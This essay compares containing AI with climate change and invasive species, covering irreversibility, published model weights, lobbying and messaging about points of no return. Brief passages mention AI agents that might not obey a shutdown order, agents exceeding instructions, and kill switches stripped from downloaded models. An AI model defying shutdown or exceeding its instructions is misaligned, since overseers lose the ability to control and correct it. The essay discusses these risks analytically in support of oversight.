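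Another essay, *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, predicted that AI safety measures would cost a trivial amount compared with the trillions of dollars needed to replace fossil fuels. It was written around 2023, before most of the recent investment in AI. The prediction still looks reasonable for testing and monitoring, but broadly restricting AI would now be very expensive.

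### Habits fade, but copies remain

Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries, whatever anyone decides later. AI is easier to contain in this respect, because dependence on it rests on skills, contracts and habits, which people can rebuild.

AI hardware also has a shorter life than power plants. Coal plants can last more than 50 years, whereas people often replace computers well before they become obsolete. Seto and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's existing power plants would emit another 307 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if each ran for 40 years, but only 98 billion if each ran for 20. If AI companies stopped buying new chips, much of the financial obstacle to restricting AI would disappear within a decade or so.

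The strongest reply is that rebuilding skills may take too long to help. Whether dependence counts as irreversible depends on the timescale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, calls a change irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that. Suppose a hospital would need five years to train enough staff to work without AI. Its dependence is reversible over 20 years, but not in time for a patient who needs treatment this week. Skills also don't recover naturally. Somebody has to pay for the training, and enough experts have to remain to provide it.

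Published model weights are much closer to an established species, and they make containment harder. In one respect they are worse than knotweed, because one saved copy can supply the whole world within hours. The best reply is that old models become less dangerous, because an attacker gains little from one once defenders have repaired every flaw it can find. But this doesn't hold for every danger, since a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no safer once better models arrive.

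*Python Hunting*, a 2025 law article by Stone and Stone, compares AI-controlled machines to the Burmese pythons in Florida's Everglades. Pet owners or breeders probably released the first snakes. The article cites research that found 99% declines in raccoons and opossums, and Florida now pays hunters to kill the pythons. Stone and Stone worry that owners will abandon delivery robots, driverless taxis or military machines that keep operating. People harmed by these machines might find nobody to sue, as with the pythons.

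The article recommends that governments consider licensing the makers and owners of risky machines, tagging each machine, requiring kill switches and paying bounties for strays. Abandoned robots should be easier to remove than pythons because they need electricity and cannot breed. These measures would work less well for downloaded models, since whoever holds a copy may be able to strip out the tag or kill switch. The comparison also concerns losing control of machines rather than depending on them, so it helps little with the question of withdrawing them.

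### People want AI, and some of them lobby for it

People burn coal for electricity, and most would happily take the same electricity without the pollution. With AI, the harm often comes from the same ability that people want, which makes containment harder. For example, a model may find software flaws for both defenders and attackers.

Climate policy became easier once clean technology was cheap. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as when *To Address AI Risks* appeared, and polluters now often save money by switching to clean technology. According to the essay, though, safe AI will probably never become cheaper than unsafe AI.

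The comparison with irreversible environmental change may be too pessimistic. Businesses do not want an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, so some safety improvements also make the product better.

AI differs from fossil fuels mainly in how hard it is to separate the benefit from the harm, rather than in how much people want it. The climate campaigner's essay says that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, but they provided the cheap energy that made industrialisation possible, which is a benefit on a similar scale.

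Ecosystems also do not lobby or plan, whereas AI companies can fund election campaigns, which makes AI politically harder to contain. This distinguishes AI from invasive species but not from climate change, since fossil fuel companies lobby too.

The best reply is that someone who can plan can also obey. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of a government order, and no official can order a snake to leave a swamp. (AI agents may be another matter, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests.)

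Lobbying can also support restriction. Seto and colleagues describe how a German law guaranteed incentives for investing in renewable energy, which created an industry that lobbied to keep them. Traditional power companies tried to overturn the policy and failed, which reassured investors and made renewables grow faster. Companies that train people to work without AI, or that test AI systems for safety, could similarly lobby for the rules that support their business.

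### No past to restore, and less time

Conservationists can often aim to restore a landscape to an earlier condition, but there is no earlier state of AI that everyone wants to return to. Some people would choose the world before ChatGPT, while others would keep today's models and stop developing new ones.

This difference makes containment neither easier nor harder overall. A shared memory of something lost can help a campaign, but a government can limit a capability without agreeing on an ideal past. Haubrock and colleagues recommend that managers of invasive species set explicit objectives, such as keeping a population below a given size for a given period within a fixed budget. A regulator could do the same for AI, for example by setting a maximum number of newly exploited software flaws per month.

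Even in natural environments, people disagree about which species were there originally. The Italian crayfish receives protection and funding in Spain, but historical documents suggest that King Philip II introduced it in the 16th century. Some geneticists and officials dispute this, and the protection continues.

AI also changes much faster than the climate. That makes containment harder, because researchers have less time to establish harm and legislators have less time to respond. The best counterargument is that fast replacement creates more chances to correct a mistake. Old power plants may run for decades after a government sets a new standard, but companies replace their main AI models every few months. A standard for new models would soon cover most use of hosted AI, provided companies could not keep old models running indefinitely.

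Environmental change can also happen quickly. Haubrock and colleagues describe an Asian seaweed that lived in a French lagoon for 13 years without causing visible harm. In 2015 it reached the Strait of Gibraltar, where it spread rapidly and smothered reefs. An AI system that has caused no trouble for years could likewise become harmful when people connect it to new tools, so a good safety record in one setting is limited evidence that the system will be safe in another.

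### Does calling a change irreversible discourage prevention?

An irreversible change cannot be undone, which is a good reason to prevent it, whereas trying to prevent an inevitable change is a waste of effort because it will happen anyway. People sometimes confuse the two. Barnett writes about "points of no return" to encourage early action, but a reader who thinks AI has already passed one might give up.

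Believing that failure is inevitable can also cause it. Suppose each country that joins an AI treaty loses 3 by joining and gains 10 if the treaty succeeds, which happens only if most countries join. A government that thinks the chance of success is 50% expects a net gain of 2 (0.5 × 10 − 3) and joins, while one that thinks the chance is 20% expects a net loss of 1 and stays out. If enough governments become pessimistic, the treaty fails, even though all of them would have gained by joining a successful one.

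There is less evidence about whether such language discourages people. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 91 scientific articles that made substantial use of the terms and found that about three quarters never defined them. They suggest that calling a change reversible or irreversible may affect how much society will pay to prevent it, but they did not test this.

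Both climate essays are more confident. *Notes from the other existential risk* says that constant messages of doom produced denial and helplessness, and *To Address AI Risks* says that they promote inactivity. Just Security describes "a kind of pragmatic defeatism" about AI in schools, businesses and medicine. All three pieces offer observations by people with relevant experience, but none compares people who heard such messages with similar people who did not.

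*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of several kinds of climate message on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy facts about the effects of climate change made people more willing to share information on social media, but less willing to do a tedious task that paid for real trees. Frightening messages may therefore encourage easy actions and discourage harder ones. The experiment tested gloomy messages in general rather than claims of irreversibility, and measured only immediate reactions, so it is modest evidence about AI.

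Precise limits can also backfire. According to the climate campaigner, many people came to see 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, although scientists had described many separate thresholds. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost and that every fraction of a degree still mattered. Naming a date after which nobody can contain AI risks the same problem if the date passes.

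Campaigners can make the opposite mistake of refusing to admit that some changes can no longer be prevented. In 1992 Al Gore called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness". He had changed his mind by 2008, but the essay argues that adaptation started late in many of the places that needed it most. If AI policymakers treated preparing for open-weight models as surrender, they might leave hospitals and power grids exposed to models that nobody can withdraw.

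Comparisons are more useful when they specify what cannot be reversed. Nobody can recall a model's published weights, for example, but governments can still stop cloud companies from offering the model, and software makers can still repair the flaws it finds. Weed managers, similarly, often control infestations they cannot eradicate. *Management inputs, site conditions, and fire history shape outcomes of invasive plant control and native recovery* cites a finding that national park managers are unlikely to eradicate an infestation larger than one hectare. Their work can still reduce the weeds, help native plants recover and stop the infestation from spreading.
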